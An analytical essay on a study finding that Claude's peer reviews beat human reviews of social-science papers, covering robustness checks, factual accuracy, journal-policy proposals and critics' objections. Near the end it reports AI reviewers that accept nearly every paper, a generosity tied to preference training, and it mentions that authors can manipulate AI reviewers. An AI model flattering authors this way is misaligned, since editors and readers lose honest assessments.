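Language models can prefer text written by other language models. King and Worthington acknowledge this and cite research that found it. 新智元 counts ten kinds of robustness check in the first version of the paper, several of which address this or related concerns.

To test whether GPT-5.5 favored the style of AI reviews, the researchers had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in that style without changing their arguments. A preference for the style should have raised their scores, but the average fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87, and none of the rewritten reviews beat the AI review.

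A judge may think a longer review is more thorough, but the researchers found that the AI review won all 44 pairs in which the two reviews had a similar number of words. Although these pairs are only a third of the sample, the human reviews should have won at least a few of them if length had been the main reason for AI's success.

The researchers also checked whether the average human score hid a few excellent reviewers among a larger number of mediocre ones. They took the top 40 percent of human reviews by rating and selected the 28 pairs in which the human came closest to the AI. The AI review won again in every case, and the highest-rated human review scored 0.7 points lower than the AI's. However, GPT-5.5's ratings determined which human reviews counted as the best, so this check would have missed anything good human reviewers do that GPT-5.5 undervalued.

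Finally, the researchers had Claude and GPT models swap the roles of reviewer and judge in 416 comparisons. AI reviews won more than 90 percent of the time whichever model judged, and the human review usually ranked last of five. 新智元 reports the figures for all four of these checks.

Together these checks make it unlikely that style or length explains the result, but they can't rule out that language models favour similar criticisms. Rewriting a human review changes its wording but not what the reviewer chose to criticise, and another company's model may favour the same kinds of criticism as Claude. Li cites research by Baumann and colleagues, who criticise the use of AI judges because AI models make similar judgements. The overlap that Kim and colleagues found between AI reviewers supports this concern. The three editors were the only judges in the Harvard study without this problem, and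 they saw ten pairs.

### Whether the reviews were accurate

Language models are well known for inventing references. In the tuned condition, Claude cited 651 works with a DOI or a preprint number, the standard identifiers for papers online. The researchers looked up every one in databases, and all 651 existed. They also examined how Claude had used a sample of these works, and 99 of the 100 uses they could assess were relevant to Claude's point. The prompt had told Claude to cite only what it found in a search, so these results don't show that a model working from memory would be equally reliable.

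A review can cite real references and still be wrong about the paper. To test for this, the researchers split the human reviews and the matched AI reviews into separate claims, hid where each claim came from, and had a model check each one against the manuscript. A claim counted as incorrect only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. 新智元 gives the example of a reviewer who complained that a paper had no robustness checks when they were in its fifth section.

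| | Human reviews | AI reviews (matched) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of claims | 956 | 1,039 |
| Incorrect | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one incorrect claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

The AI reviews had about a third of the human error rate. EconoTimes reports that the 1,039 assessments of AI claims cover only 959 different claims. This is probably because ten papers had two human reviewers, so the AI reviews of those papers entered the comparison twice.

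A weakness of this test is that a model did the checking, so the researchers checked the model too. People reviewed 90 of its decisions and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly marked one of Claude's claims as incorrect, so these mistakes counted against the AI side. The researchers also inserted 258 false statements, made by changing a few words so that a claim meant the opposite. The model caught all of them and rejected none of an equal number of true statements.

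These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, whose scientists found that all three AI models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but the two studies defined a mistake differently. The Harvard test counted misreadings of the paper, while Kim and colleagues asked scientists whether a criticism was correct, which often depends on knowledge of the field. The Harvard test would probably have missed GPT-5.2's mistaken criticism of the particle physics paper, for example, because a manuscript would rarely contain evidence against such a criticism. Claims that the model could not verify also counted toward the total number of claims in the Harvard test but not as errors, so a reviewer who made many of them would have looked more accurate.

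Within those limits, rapidPeer's experts misread papers more often than Claude did. This is striking because the Harvard test catches reviewers who call something missing when it is in the paper, a common fault of the AI models in Kim and colleagues' study. Authors still have reason to be careful, because more than a third of the AI reviews contained at least one claim that the paper contradicted.

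### Whether Claude already knew the papers

Some of the older papers have presumably appeared in journals since their authors sent them to rapidPeer. If Claude's training data included the published versions, Claude might have known how the authors later fixed the problems in their drafts, or what other researchers said about the finished papers, which a human reviewer in 2019 could not have known.

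The researchers tested whether Claude was relying on knowledge of the papers' later versions by comparing the ratings of its reviews for papers from different years. If it was, its reviews should be better for old papers than for new ones, because its training data is much less likely to cover later versions of recent drafts. According to 新智元, Claude's reviews in the matched condition averaged 8.2 for papers from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 for papers from 2025 and 2026. This small difference suggests that later publications gave Claude little or no advantage.

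This check covers the matched condition, in which Claude had no web access. In the tuned condition, Claude might have found a later version of the paper while searching for related work. But web access can't explain Claude's overall lead, because Claude won all 134 pairs in the matched condition.

### What the experiment did not measure

King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. That would have required authors to revise their papers using one review or the other, and someone to compare the revised papers. The authors did not judge the AI reviews either.

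The experiment tested which of two reviews was better, but an author who can have both needs to know what the human review adds to the AI review. A human review that loses the comparison may still contain a criticism that the AI review lacks, and one such criticism may be worth the reviewer's fee. A win rate, even one of 100 percent, does not show how often that happens.

The study also did not test editorial decisions, since neither rapidPeer's reviewers nor Claude had to say whether a journal should publish the paper. The researchers did not measure how science as a whole would change if AI reviews became normal. According to EconoTimes, they raise concerns that wide use of AI could narrow the range of research perspectives and concentrate influence in a few providers, and they say that knowing whether the results hold outside rapidPeer and the social sciences would take more evidence.

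The study probably understates AI's ability, because newer models were already available when it came out. On 24 October, two days after the date on the first version, Turner had Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's own paper as if they had submitted it to the journal *PNAS*. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (1 December 2026) reports that the same model beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. Reviewing a paper is a different skill, but repeating the experiment with current models would more likely widen the gap than close it.

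## What King and Worthington proposed for journals

In the last part of the Harvard paper, King and Worthington present options for how journals might respond to its results. 字母榜 reports that the discussion goes as far as ending routine human peer review. AI would do most of the checking, human editors would keep the final decision, and outside experts would step in only when an editor needed them.

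Turner quotes one way a journal could do this. The journal would publish an official prompt for AI review. Authors would use it to revise their paper, then submit the paper with the final AI review and a letter "explaining any remaining open questions or disagreements with AI". The editor could compare these documents with a second AI review, generated from a private prompt. The editor would make the decision, calling in human reviewers for hard cases. Turner notes that Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, had already made a similar proposal, half seriously, that included the public prompt.

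An official prompt might look much like the one in the tuned condition, presumably with the journal's own requirements added, such as rules on sharing data. The journal would also have to decide whether the AI review should recommend accepting or rejecting the paper. An AI review without a recommendation, like rapidPeer's human reviews, would leave more of the judgement to the editor.

### One manuscript under both procedures

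Suppose a political scientist has drafted a paper on whether closing polling stations lowers turnout. She compares districts that lost stations with districts that kept them. Her draft has a serious flaw because turnout in the first group was already falling before the closures.

Under the ordinary procedure, she submits the draft and the editor invites reviewers, some of whom decline. Two reports arrive after five months, within Worthington's estimate of two months to a year. One reviewer has noticed the flaw, and the other wants her to cite more earlier studies. The editor asks her to revise and resubmit, and she spends two months on a new analysis. The reviewers take three months to read the revision, and the editor accepts the paper two weeks later.

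Under the proposed procedure, she runs the official prompt on her draft before submitting it and gets the AI review the same day. The review identifies the flaw and the missing studies. It also says she tried only one definition of turnout, although her appendix tests another. She spends the same two months on the new analysis and runs the prompt again after each major change. The final review repeats the mistake about the appendix and requests a survey of voters that she can't afford. She answers both points in her letter and submits everything. The editor reads the paper, the AI review and the letter, then runs the private prompt and finds no new problem. The editor accepts the paper after a week and a half.

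| Stage | Ordinary procedure | Proposed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| First reviews | 5 months, two people | Same day, AI |
| Author's revision | 2 months | 2 months |
| Review of the revision | 3 months, the same two people | Same day, AI |
| Editor's decision | 2 weeks | A week and a half |
| Total | About 10½ months | About 2½ months |

King asked Jones to "imagine a review process that takes a week and a half" and called the opportunities to make the process more efficient "enormous". In this example, that figure covers only the time after submission. The author needs as long as before to fix her paper, but she now does it before submitting. The time saved comes from not waiting for reviewers. In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, Nesseler (2026) finds it unacceptable that authors wait half a year for reports that their own AI could have written in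 seconds.

Hard cases would still be slow. If human reviews add five months (about 150 days) and the editor asks for them on a fifth of submissions, the average time at the journal is 10 + 0.2 × 150 = 40 days. If the editor asks for them on half, the average is 85 days. Both averages are much shorter than the eight and a half months the journal took in the ordinary procedure above, but researchers whose papers are hard cases would notice little improvement.

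### Tact and hostility

King and Worthington also hope to reduce hostile exchanges. Jones reports the related point that reviewers, authors and editors try not to offend each other. This tact can make papers worse. An author who thinks a reviewer's request is pointless may still comply, because the same reviewer will probably read the revision. An editor may hesitate to overrule a poor report because a colleague wrote it for free. With an AI review, neither has to worry about anyone's feelings, so the political scientist can write that the review overlooked her appendix.

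It's less clear that authors and editors would get along better. A rejected author can now blame an anonymous reviewer, but under the proposal there would often be no reviewer, and the author would know that the editor had made the decision. Authors might also keep complying with pointless requests if they suspected that editors preferred a letter with no disagreements. A journal could discourage this by publishing examples of accepted papers whose authors had rejected some of the AI's advice.

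### Evidence for the author's part and the editor's part

The experiment gives good support to the pre-submission part of the procedure, in which authors get an AI review as advice. Authors can do this without waiting for journals to change their rules. Turner recommends giving a current model the manuscript and the journal's reviewer guidelines, then drafting a reply as if a person had written the review. Bloom tried an AI review on a paper he had already submitted to a leading cognitive science journal. Claude recommended rejecting it and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had run the review before submitting.

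Even here, the proposal goes beyond the experiment, in which no author revised a paper and sent it back to Claude. Several rounds might keep improving a paper, or they might soon produce only trivial objections. A model asked for criticism will usually find something to criticise, so authors would need some idea of when to stop. The letter helps because it lets them submit with objections still open.

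Much less evidence supports the editor's part. It assumes that a review which helps an author revise also helps an editor choose between papers, and the experiment did not test that.

The proposal also depends on editors having time to judge. Reviewers now do much of the detailed reading, and without them editors would have to do more of it. At a journal that receives 1,000 submissions a year, spending two hours on each set of documents would take 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time job, and most editors already have another full-time job. Fast decisions could also attract more submissions, because a rejection after ten days delays an author far less than one after five months. Since most journals don't pay their reviewers, using fewer of them wouldn't free up money to hire editors.

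Finally, authors have to use the prompt honestly. A journal can easily check part of this by running the official prompt itself on the submitted version. The letter replying to the AI review is harder to check, and if the author has a model write it, the editor learns little about what the author thinks. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers, as Ananya reported in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026).

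Honesty is a problem in the ordinary procedure too. 新智元 describes an experiment at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, that randomly assigned some reviewers to a group barred from using AI. Of those in the group who answered a survey, 22.5 percent admitted using it anyway. So an editor today may unknowingly receive an AI review, written with a prompt that nobody at the journal has seen. With an official AI review, the editor would at least know where it came from.

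### Writing for a public prompt

Authors would certainly write with the public prompt in mind, and to some extent they should. If the prompt tells the model to look for missing robustness checks, authors will add them before submitting, which will improve many papers.

Authors may neglect whatever the prompt leaves out. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a blog post that appeared before the Harvard study, makes this argument about checks that are good habits, such as testing how far results depend on the researcher's choices. It argues that once every paper must include such checks, authors put more effort into displaying rigour and less into work that earns no reward, such as better theory or exploratory research. The post predicts this even if the AI tool only informs human reviewers. The political scientist, for example, might use her two months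 to add six more statistical tests and never ask why people stop voting when their polling station closes.

A private prompt helps with part of this problem. If it covers matters the public prompt omits, such as whether the theory explains the findings, a paper polished only for the public prompt will do worse. Authors who know a second review is coming, but not what it will cover, have a reason to improve the whole paper.

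How much the private prompt helps depends on how different the second review is from the first. If both prompts go to the same model, both reviews are likely to miss whatever that model tends to miss. Using another company's model may not help enough, because Kim and colleagues found overlap between competing companies' models. The private prompt therefore works better against authors who tailor their papers to the wording of the public one than against weaknesses the models share.

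Secrecy is also unfair to the author, who can reply to the official review but not to objections she hasn't seen. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends AI reviews that authors can contest, limited to tasks the journal can validate. By that standard, an editor who plans to reject a paper because of the private review should first send the author that review's objections. The prompt could stay private, but the decision would take longer than a week and a half.

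### Responsibility for errors

King and Worthington list unclear accountability among the known worries about AI reviews. Under their procedure, the author would still answer for the paper and the editor for the decision, but the review would often come from an AI, which can't be held accountable.

The author's letter gives some protection, mainly against false criticisms. Authors know their own papers and have every reason to point out such mistakes, which is useful because many of Claude's reviews in the experiment contained one. Authors have much less reason to point out a flaw that the AI review missed, if they know about it at all. If the official review had overlooked the earlier fall in turnout, the editor would have had to rely on the private review or on their own knowledge of the subject.

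An error in an official prompt would also affect many papers at once, whereas a human reviewer's misunderstanding of a method affects only one. If the prompt leads the model to misinterpret a method, every author who uses that method may receive the same bad advice. But those authors could compare their reviews and complain, and the journal could then correct the prompt for everyone, while it has no comparable way to correct all its human reviewers. Whoever writes the prompt would therefore take over some of the editor's influence, and authors would need to know who that person was.

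The procedure deals better with two of the other risks that King and Worthington list, confidentiality and bias in favour of famous authors and institutions. Authors who run the official prompt themselves choose to share their own draft, and the journal can ask permission for the private review at submission. AI models can learn the bias from human writing, but authors can take their names off the paper before the model reads it. The editor might still know who they are, and the editor's own bias would matter more with fewer outside opinions.

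### Novel papers and hard cases

King and Worthington also list the risk that AI fails to recognise or reward novelty. Suppose the political scientist proposes an unfamiliar theory of why people vote, and the AI review calls it speculative and of minor interest. She can defend the theory in her letter, and the editor can send the paper to human reviewers.

That works only if the editor sees that the paper is a hard case. This is obvious when the public and private reviews disagree, but if both confidently call a paper minor, it looks like an easy rejection, even though it may be the paper that most needs an expert's opinion. An editor could ask for human reviews whenever an author disputes the AI's view of the paper's importance, but before long most authors would dispute it. Sending a random sample of submissions to human reviewers would be harder for authors to exploit, and editors would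 learn how often the AI reviews undervalue good work. Human reviewers would also make mistakes, and King and Worthington cite evidence that they resist unorthodox findings.

Editors would then have to decide whether these reviewers should see the AI review. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, argues that two reviewers who read the same AI assessment may make the same mistakes and miss the same problems, which leaves the editor with less information. Giving the assessment to only one of them can work better, because the other still investigates independently. Even an assessment that arrives after the reviews can change what reviewers investigate, if they know beforehand which issues it will cover. They could learn this from a public prompt. They might then sensibly leave routine checks to the AI and concentrate on the theory, but they might also skip a check that the AI does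 badly.

Gans, in *what to do about ai referee reports*, suggests that editors first generate an AI report, then have a language model assess what each human report adds to it. The editor's private AI review in the Harvard proposal could serve as that first report, and after a year or two the journal would have some idea of which papers were worth sending to people. But the model might fail to recognize the value of a human insight for the same reason that it failed to produce one.

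### The risk of more uniform research

King and Worthington concede that research perspectives could narrow, among other downsides. Nesseler expects AI-assisted reviewing to favour ordinary research that avoids controversy. Erz rejects the main implication of King and Worthington's paper but thinks they treat its wider consequences thoroughly.

The proposal could make research more uniform at two stages. Authors would revise their papers to satisfy similar AI reviewers before any editor read them, and editors would then choose among those papers with the help of similar models. The second stage would affect unusual papers most, because they often depend on finding one journal willing to publish them.

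If each journal has a 30 percent chance of undervaluing a novel paper, and three journals judge it independently, the chance that all three undervalue it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. If all three follow the same model, and the model gives the same judgement each time, the chance remains 30 percent. Real journals would fall between these two cases, because human reviewers share some prejudices and editors can overrule a model. Disagreement between reviewers makes any single decision less reliable, but it also gives an unusual paper more than one real chance of acceptance.

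Journals could preserve some variety by writing different prompts, which is easier than finding different reviewers, but they would have less control over the models. EconoTimes reports that the authors also worry about influence passing to a few providers. If many journals used the same company's model, an update could change what they all counted as a serious flaw without any editor deciding on it. A journal could keep using an older version until it had tested the new one, but only while the company still offered it.

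Some of these risks would be fairly easy to study. UC Davis recommends pilot experiments that measure speed, the accuracy of decisions, reviewers' effort and the treatment of novel or risky work. Gans proposes that journals randomly vary which reviewers receive the AI assessment and then compare how much the reviewers disagree, which can be done without knowing how good each paper is. A journal could test the Harvard proposal similarly by randomly assigning submissions to the new procedure or the ordinary one. It would learn within months how the new procedure affects speed. One journal's trial could not show whether research as a whole becomes more uniform, because authors could still take rejected papers to journals that work differently.

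## How other researchers answered the study

Researchers were arguing about the study online within days. On 27 October, Erz, who writes about computational social science, sorted the reactions into three groups. Some people welcomed an escape from unpaid reviewing, some believed on principle that humans must review one another's work, and others had found problems in the paper and its appendix. Erz agreed with the last two groups.

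Much of the argument was about whether the experiment supports the study's conclusion. The rest was about what human reviewers are for, a question that a better experiment wouldn't settle.

### The sample and the review areas

Erz was suspicious of a win rate near 100 percent because, he wrote, social scientists are usually happy with an effect that explains about 30 percent of the variation in an outcome. But a win rate doesn't measure explained variation. It approaches 100 percent whenever the average gap between two groups is large compared with how much the gap varies. The tuned AI reviews scored 2.7 points higher than the human reviews on average. If that gap had a standard deviation of one point, the human review would win only about one pair in 290. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it would win about five of the 134 pairs. So the result isn't implausible. It shows that GPT-5.5's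 scoring was very consistent, though the scores could still be consistently wrong.

His more specific objections come from Per Engzell, Lauren Donohue and others who had read the appendix. One is that almost all the papers were quantitative. If so, the study provides little evidence about how well AI reviews interview studies, ethnography or historical research. The quality of such work depends heavily on whether an interpretation fits material that the paper quotes only in part.

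None of the robustness checks that 新智元 describes separates the papers by method. AI won every comparison in the matched condition, including any with qualitative papers, but a few wins are weak evidence. With no human wins in 134 pairs, the true human win rate is probably below about 2 percent for papers like most of those in the sample. But if only five were purely qualitative, human reviewers who would win 45 percent of such comparisons in the long run would still lose all five about one time in twenty. King and Worthington accept that extending the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences requires more evidence, but this objection also applies within the social sciences.

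Critics also objected that a language model had drawn up the seven review areas. Dolan describes the areas as rapidPeer's own, and 新智元 reports that the service's guidelines have 13 points. These accounts would be consistent if a model had condensed the guidelines into the seven areas.

If the list left out something human experts do well, such as judging whether a proposed study is feasible, even the overall ranking could be affected. Jones reports that GPT-5.5 and the former editors received the same rapidPeer criteria, so neither would have been prompted to consider anything missing from those criteria. Erz acknowledges that the researchers had experts double-check the findings. A more direct test would be to ask authors what they want from a review before showing them any, then check whether the seven areas cover it.

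### Whether AI models think alike

Li objected on 31 October that AI models think alike. If so, GPT-5.5's 134 verdicts would be more like one opinion repeated 134 times. The case for AI would then rest mainly on the ten pairs the editors saw and on the check for false claims.

Li cites Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) for this objection. They argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that today's AI systems should not write reviews at all. They set two minimum conditions for automating reviews, and the AI reviewers they tested failed both. AI reviews must preserve the variety of expert opinion, and authors must not be able to raise their scores without improving the science.

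To measure variety, they analyzed all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. An AI detector had classified 21 percent of the reviews as entirely AI-written. The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. AI reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the other reviews. The difference is small, since a random pair of AI reviews would be more similar than a random pair of other reviews about 58 percent of the time.

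The differences were larger when the researchers had GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 of the papers themselves:

| Average similarity | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

Some of this similarity is in the wording, which the measure also counts. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, while no phrase in the conference's own reviews appeared in reviews of even 1 percent of them. But the difference between human and AI reviews of the same paper grew when the researchers compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so stock phrases in the summaries don't explain the difference.

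These repeated questions expose a limit of the Harvard design. A judge who sees one pair of reviews at a time can't notice that the AI reviewer asks the same question about one in five papers, so the question seems specific to this paper, as it does to the author. It may still be a good question, but an editor who handled hundreds of such reviews would learn to discount it. King and Worthington were aware of a related danger, as even the first version of their paper cites research showing that overall quality scores can be too high for AI reviews that are fluent but generic.

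Baumann and colleagues studied AI reviewers, not AI judges that compare reviews, so Li's conclusion goes a step beyond their evidence. *LitReview Arena* (2026) is more relevant to that conclusion because it compared experts with AI judges in assessing literature reviews by AI agents. Two models from different companies agreed with each other more than 70 percent of the time on every quality they assessed, even those on which they often disagreed with the experts. The paper attributes this to preferences that the models share, perhaps for fluent writing and tidy formatting. The experts agreed with one another 86 percent of the time on overall usefulness, so differences in personal taste don't fully explain the models' disagreement with them.

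Other evidence makes models look less alike, or more like people. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that on 504 ICLR papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the average human score than a typical human reviewer did (0.882 against 0.835, where 1 is a perfect match). GPT-5.5, the judge in the Harvard study, scored 0.811, a little worse than the human reviewers. The paper seems to contradict Baumann and colleagues, who found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores for the same papers, compared with 0.49 between AI reviewers. However, the measure in *Style over Substance?* rewards being close to the average, so a model that gave every paper the same middling score could do well on it even if its scores didn't correlate with anyone's.

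*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found large differences between six AI reviewers rating the same 150 papers. Three rated at least 96 percent of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while others gave much lower ratings. But models can differ in how high their ratings are and still rate the same papers best, just as a strict and a lenient teacher may rank a class in the same order. This finding is therefore a weaker answer to Li than it first appears.

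The check for false claims answers Li's objection better than the study's other checks do, because whether a paper contains a robustness test is a matter of fact. Even if Li is right about GPT-5.5, Claude still described the papers more accurately than rapidPeer's experts did. In that case, the finding would be useful but much narrower than the claim in the study's title.

### Editors who had not read the papers

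The former editors don't share an AI model's preferences but, as Li complained, they had not read the papers. According to Erz, Engzell also complained that they seem not to have been experts on the papers' topics. If so, their 26 votes out of 30 show only which review looks better to an experienced reader.

Erz also wanted a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which shows how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. His concern was the review areas, but the editors' votes also give enough information to calculate it. They chose the AI review 87 percent of the time, so two editors voting independently at that rate would agree on 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77 percent of pairs. They actually agreed on 80 percent:

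kappa = (0.80 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) = 0.13

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. So there is little sign that the editors agreed on the pairs in which the human review was better. They still shared a preference for the AI reviews. Kappa is often low when nearly all votes go the same way, and ten pairs are too few to estimate it well.

The two checks in which a model read the manuscripts partly make up for what the editors hadn't read, but neither involves a person who knows the field. The easiest remedy would be to send the AI reviews to the authors, who know their papers better than any editor and have already rated the human reviews. Those whose papers date from 2019 may not remember much, but those with papers from the last year or two could say which criticisms were right and which they would act on.

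### What the revision changed

King and Worthington dated their revision 28 October, a day after Erz's post and three days before Li's, so it can't have been a reply to Li. The revision left the abstract unchanged, including the claim that AI reviews are better "by every measure we could construct".

King and Worthington mainly changed how they present the evidence. The first version went straight from the results to journal policy, with no separate section for the robustness checks. They now give the checks their own section, with at least eleven numbered parts. They also moved the table of authors' ratings from the appendix into the paper, and the final discussion now covers "remaining threats to different inferences" before policy. They are right to distinguish between inferences, because the evidence that AI gives authors better advice is much stronger than the evidence that journals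 could do without human reviewers.

The check in which GPT-5.5 read the manuscripts may also have been added after the first version, since Dolan describes it in mid-November but 新智元's long account of the first version doesn't mention it. If King and Worthington added it in response to critics, they addressed the right criticism but used the same judge. The number of human judgements stayed at 30, and adding more would have done the most to answer both Erz's and Li's objections.

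### Who should decide what to publish

Turner accepted the main result, though he disliked the word "dominate" in the title. In March he had argued, with Agnieszka Swiatecka-Urban and Arjun Krishnan, that AI should check the quality and consistency of reviews while people judged novelty and feasibility. After reading the Harvard study, he thought this division might be too conservative for the part of reviewing that helps authors improve a paper. Turner also had a personal reason to want a faster system, because his own paper on relieving overburdened reviewers had been in peer review for more than six months, partly because a reviewer stopped responding after the authors returned their revision in under a week.

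Turner still wants a person to make the decision to publish. He argues that whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal is a judgement about what a field should read, and that somebody accountable has to make it.

An advocate of AI review could accept all of this and still argue for replacing human reviewers. The editor is the accountable person and would remain so if a model gave the advice. Reviewers are usually anonymous and answer only to the editor, so replacing them removes less accountability than Turner's argument suggests. Turner would need to show that editors make better decisions with human advice.

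There is some evidence for that. Baumann and colleagues compared scores with decisions for 8,015 ICLR papers that had received both human and AI reviews. When an accepted and a rejected paper were picked at random, the average human score was higher for the accepted one about 82 percent of the time, and the average AI score 71 percent. But human reviews far outnumbered AI reviews at the conference, so the human averages usually drew on more opinions and probably influenced the decisions more. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reached 71 percent, although its scores had played no part in the decisions. AI can therefore predict to some extent what a conference will accept, but not well enough to choose papers by itself, and a conference's decision doesn't prove that a paper is important.

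Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, divides reviewing between people and machines almost as Turner does, and proposes a way to organise it. Authors would submit a short brief for people to read and a technical appendix for machines to verify. People would judge whether the work is worth pursuing, machines would check whether its claims hold up, and a paper would have to pass both reviews. Kostakos grants that "worthwhile" is subjective, and even that a model might choose a field's goals as rationally as people can. He replies that reviewers already let their taste decide and call it a judgement of soundness. If they had to say openly that they found a paper uninteresting, the author could dispute it.

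This is a good reason to separate the two judgements, but it doesn't show that people must make the second one. Turner's point about accountability supports that claim better than any argument about ability. If a journal neglects an important line of research for ten years, its readers can ask the editors to explain themselves or resign.

### Erz on what science is about

Erz believes that models are excellent at reviewing papers, and for several years he has used one to look for remaining problems in his own drafts before showing them to a colleague or a journal. He mainly disagrees with the inference from "AI reviews papers more efficiently" to "people should stop reviewing them". He thinks this raises a fundamental question about what science is, which few people had asked.

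The step assumes that the value of peer review lies in the report, but the study never tests this assumption. If it is true, the job should go to whoever writes the best report most cheaply. Erz agrees that the reports are good but still rejects the conclusion, so he must value something else about reviewing.

The most plausible candidate is the reviewing itself. To review a paper, a researcher has to follow its argument, decide whether to believe it, and give reasons to someone who can reply. Arguably, a claim becomes scientific knowledge partly because other people who understand it have examined and accepted it. A model's report may list more faults, but nobody has been persuaded of anything when the model finishes. On this view, the Harvard experiment compared only the reports, which are by-products, and left out the activity that matters.

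Journal review fits this defence poorly. Two or three people read a paper, usually anonymously, and most readers never learn what they thought. Desk-rejected papers don't go to reviewers at all. Researchers examine one another's work far more seriously when they try to build on it after publication, and they could start earlier if papers didn't spend months in review. Someone who shares Erz's view of science might therefore want AI to do the checking so that researchers have more time to read and argue.

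The training that reviewing provides would be harder to replace. In an essay about AI and peer review, Verma (2026) notes that early-career researchers, mainly graduate students, postdocs and junior professors, do much of the reviewing. They learn from it how to judge a paper that isn't their own. If AI took over, comparing reports wouldn't reveal the loss, because it would appear years later in how well those people judged research as editors. Universities could teach the skill in other ways, for example by having students review a paper and then compare their review with an AI's, but they would have to decide to do it.

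### Thirty comments to answer

Li also worries about the work that AI reviews would create for journal authors. Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper and imagines the despair of authors who have to respond to each one.

*PeerReveal* (2026), a paper on detecting AI reviews, has figures that bear on this. A model split 5,430 reviews into separate claims, of which three kinds matter here:

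| Average claims per review | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of the paper | 6.9 | 18.3 |
| Constructive suggestions | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Questions and requests for clarification | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Total | 18.2 | 26.4 |

The AI reviews made almost 50 percent more claims than the human reviews, but fewer suggestions. About 40 percent of the claims in human reviews were suggestions for improving the paper, compared with 17 percent in AI reviews. Some judgements are praise and need no answer, but an author who receives an AI review still has more judgements to deal with and less advice on how to do so.

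Instructions such as the tuned prompt's ban on padding or Kim and colleagues' limit of five criticisms can change this. A journal could also tell authors which comments they have to answer. Under King and Worthington's proposal, authors would write only about the points they still dispute. The burden Li describes comes mostly from reviewers who paste in whatever a model produces and from editors who pass it on. Both could happen even at a journal that bans AI.

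Li accepts that bans are hard to enforce. A reviewer whose report looks like AI can say that AI only polished it, and the journal can't prove otherwise. Li therefore wants editors to be able to discard a review if they strongly suspect that AI wrote all of it. This would spare authors a lot of work, but an editor could also use it to discard an inconvenient review by a person whose writing resembles AI's. Li also suggests that journals give reviewers automatic AI feedback on their reports, as the ICLR trial did. That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Li's conclusion that human expert review "without the influence of AI" is essential to scientific publishing.

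Li writes that authors and reviewers generally say no when researchers ask them whether AI reviews are better. This claim, too, is stronger than the evidence for it. The Review Commons survey supports it, but respondents to the much larger AAAI-26 survey preferred the AI reviews on most criteria, as Li acknowledges. Li expects that authors would be less favourable if they had to answer every point, which is a reasonable guess that nobody has tested.

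### The tired median reviewer

Paul Bloom also made a case for AI review, in an essay for the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that Turner summarises. He argued that AI should be compared with the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and working for free, rather than with an ideal one. Bloom suggested having researchers and editors from different fields compare human and AI reviews of the same papers. King and Worthington ran a version of this experiment with much stronger human reviews than Bloom had asked for, and AI still won. If their result holds, AI should beat the median journal reviewer by a wider margin.

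But journals rarely rely on one reviewer. Suppose one reviewer in five knows something about a paper that no model would notice. The median reviewer would lack this knowledge, and a comparison of typical reviews would favour AI. With three reviewers, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. A journal that replaced all three because of that comparison would lose this knowledge on about half of its papers. The figure of one in five is invented, and the true share could be much lower, but studies of typical reviews can't measure it.

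Bloom also assumes that the median reviewer is still human. Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI tools while reviewing, and an AI detector classified a fifth of the ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-written. The alternative to an official AI review is therefore sometimes an unofficial one, which supports Bloom's position better than the tiredness of human reviewers does.

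### Generous models and checks that authors can game

Two warnings appeared before the Harvard study, so neither is a criticism of it, but both apply to what King and Worthington propose.

In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, published on 6 October, Verma describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 anonymised manuscripts from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, following the association's reviewer guidelines. Each model reviewed each paper three times at several settings. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted almost two thirds, whereas the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter.

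Verma relates this to how companies train models. People compare a model's possible answers and say which they prefer, and these preferences shape its later behaviour. The models in the experiment strongly emphasised care, tolerance of other people's views and benevolence. These are good qualities in an assistant, but a reviewer sometimes has to tell an author that a paper isn't good enough.

Some of the gap arises because conferences have limited room and turn down sound papers, while Verma's team gave the models no target acceptance rate. A model that accepted every sound paper was therefore not necessarily wrong about any of them. The two newer models were also much stricter than the other four. Instructions can also affect how generous a model is, as Leblanc and Picek found when they made one AI reviewer harsher. But three of the AI reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, a study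 from November, still rated nearly every paper as worth accepting, while ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4 percent of its submissions. Before a journal let an AI review influence its decisions, it would have to test that model and prompt on papers whose outcomes it already knew.

None of this affects the Harvard result directly, because Claude didn't recommend accepting or rejecting anything. A kind verdict at the end does little harm to an author who wants to improve a draft, because what they need is the list of faults.

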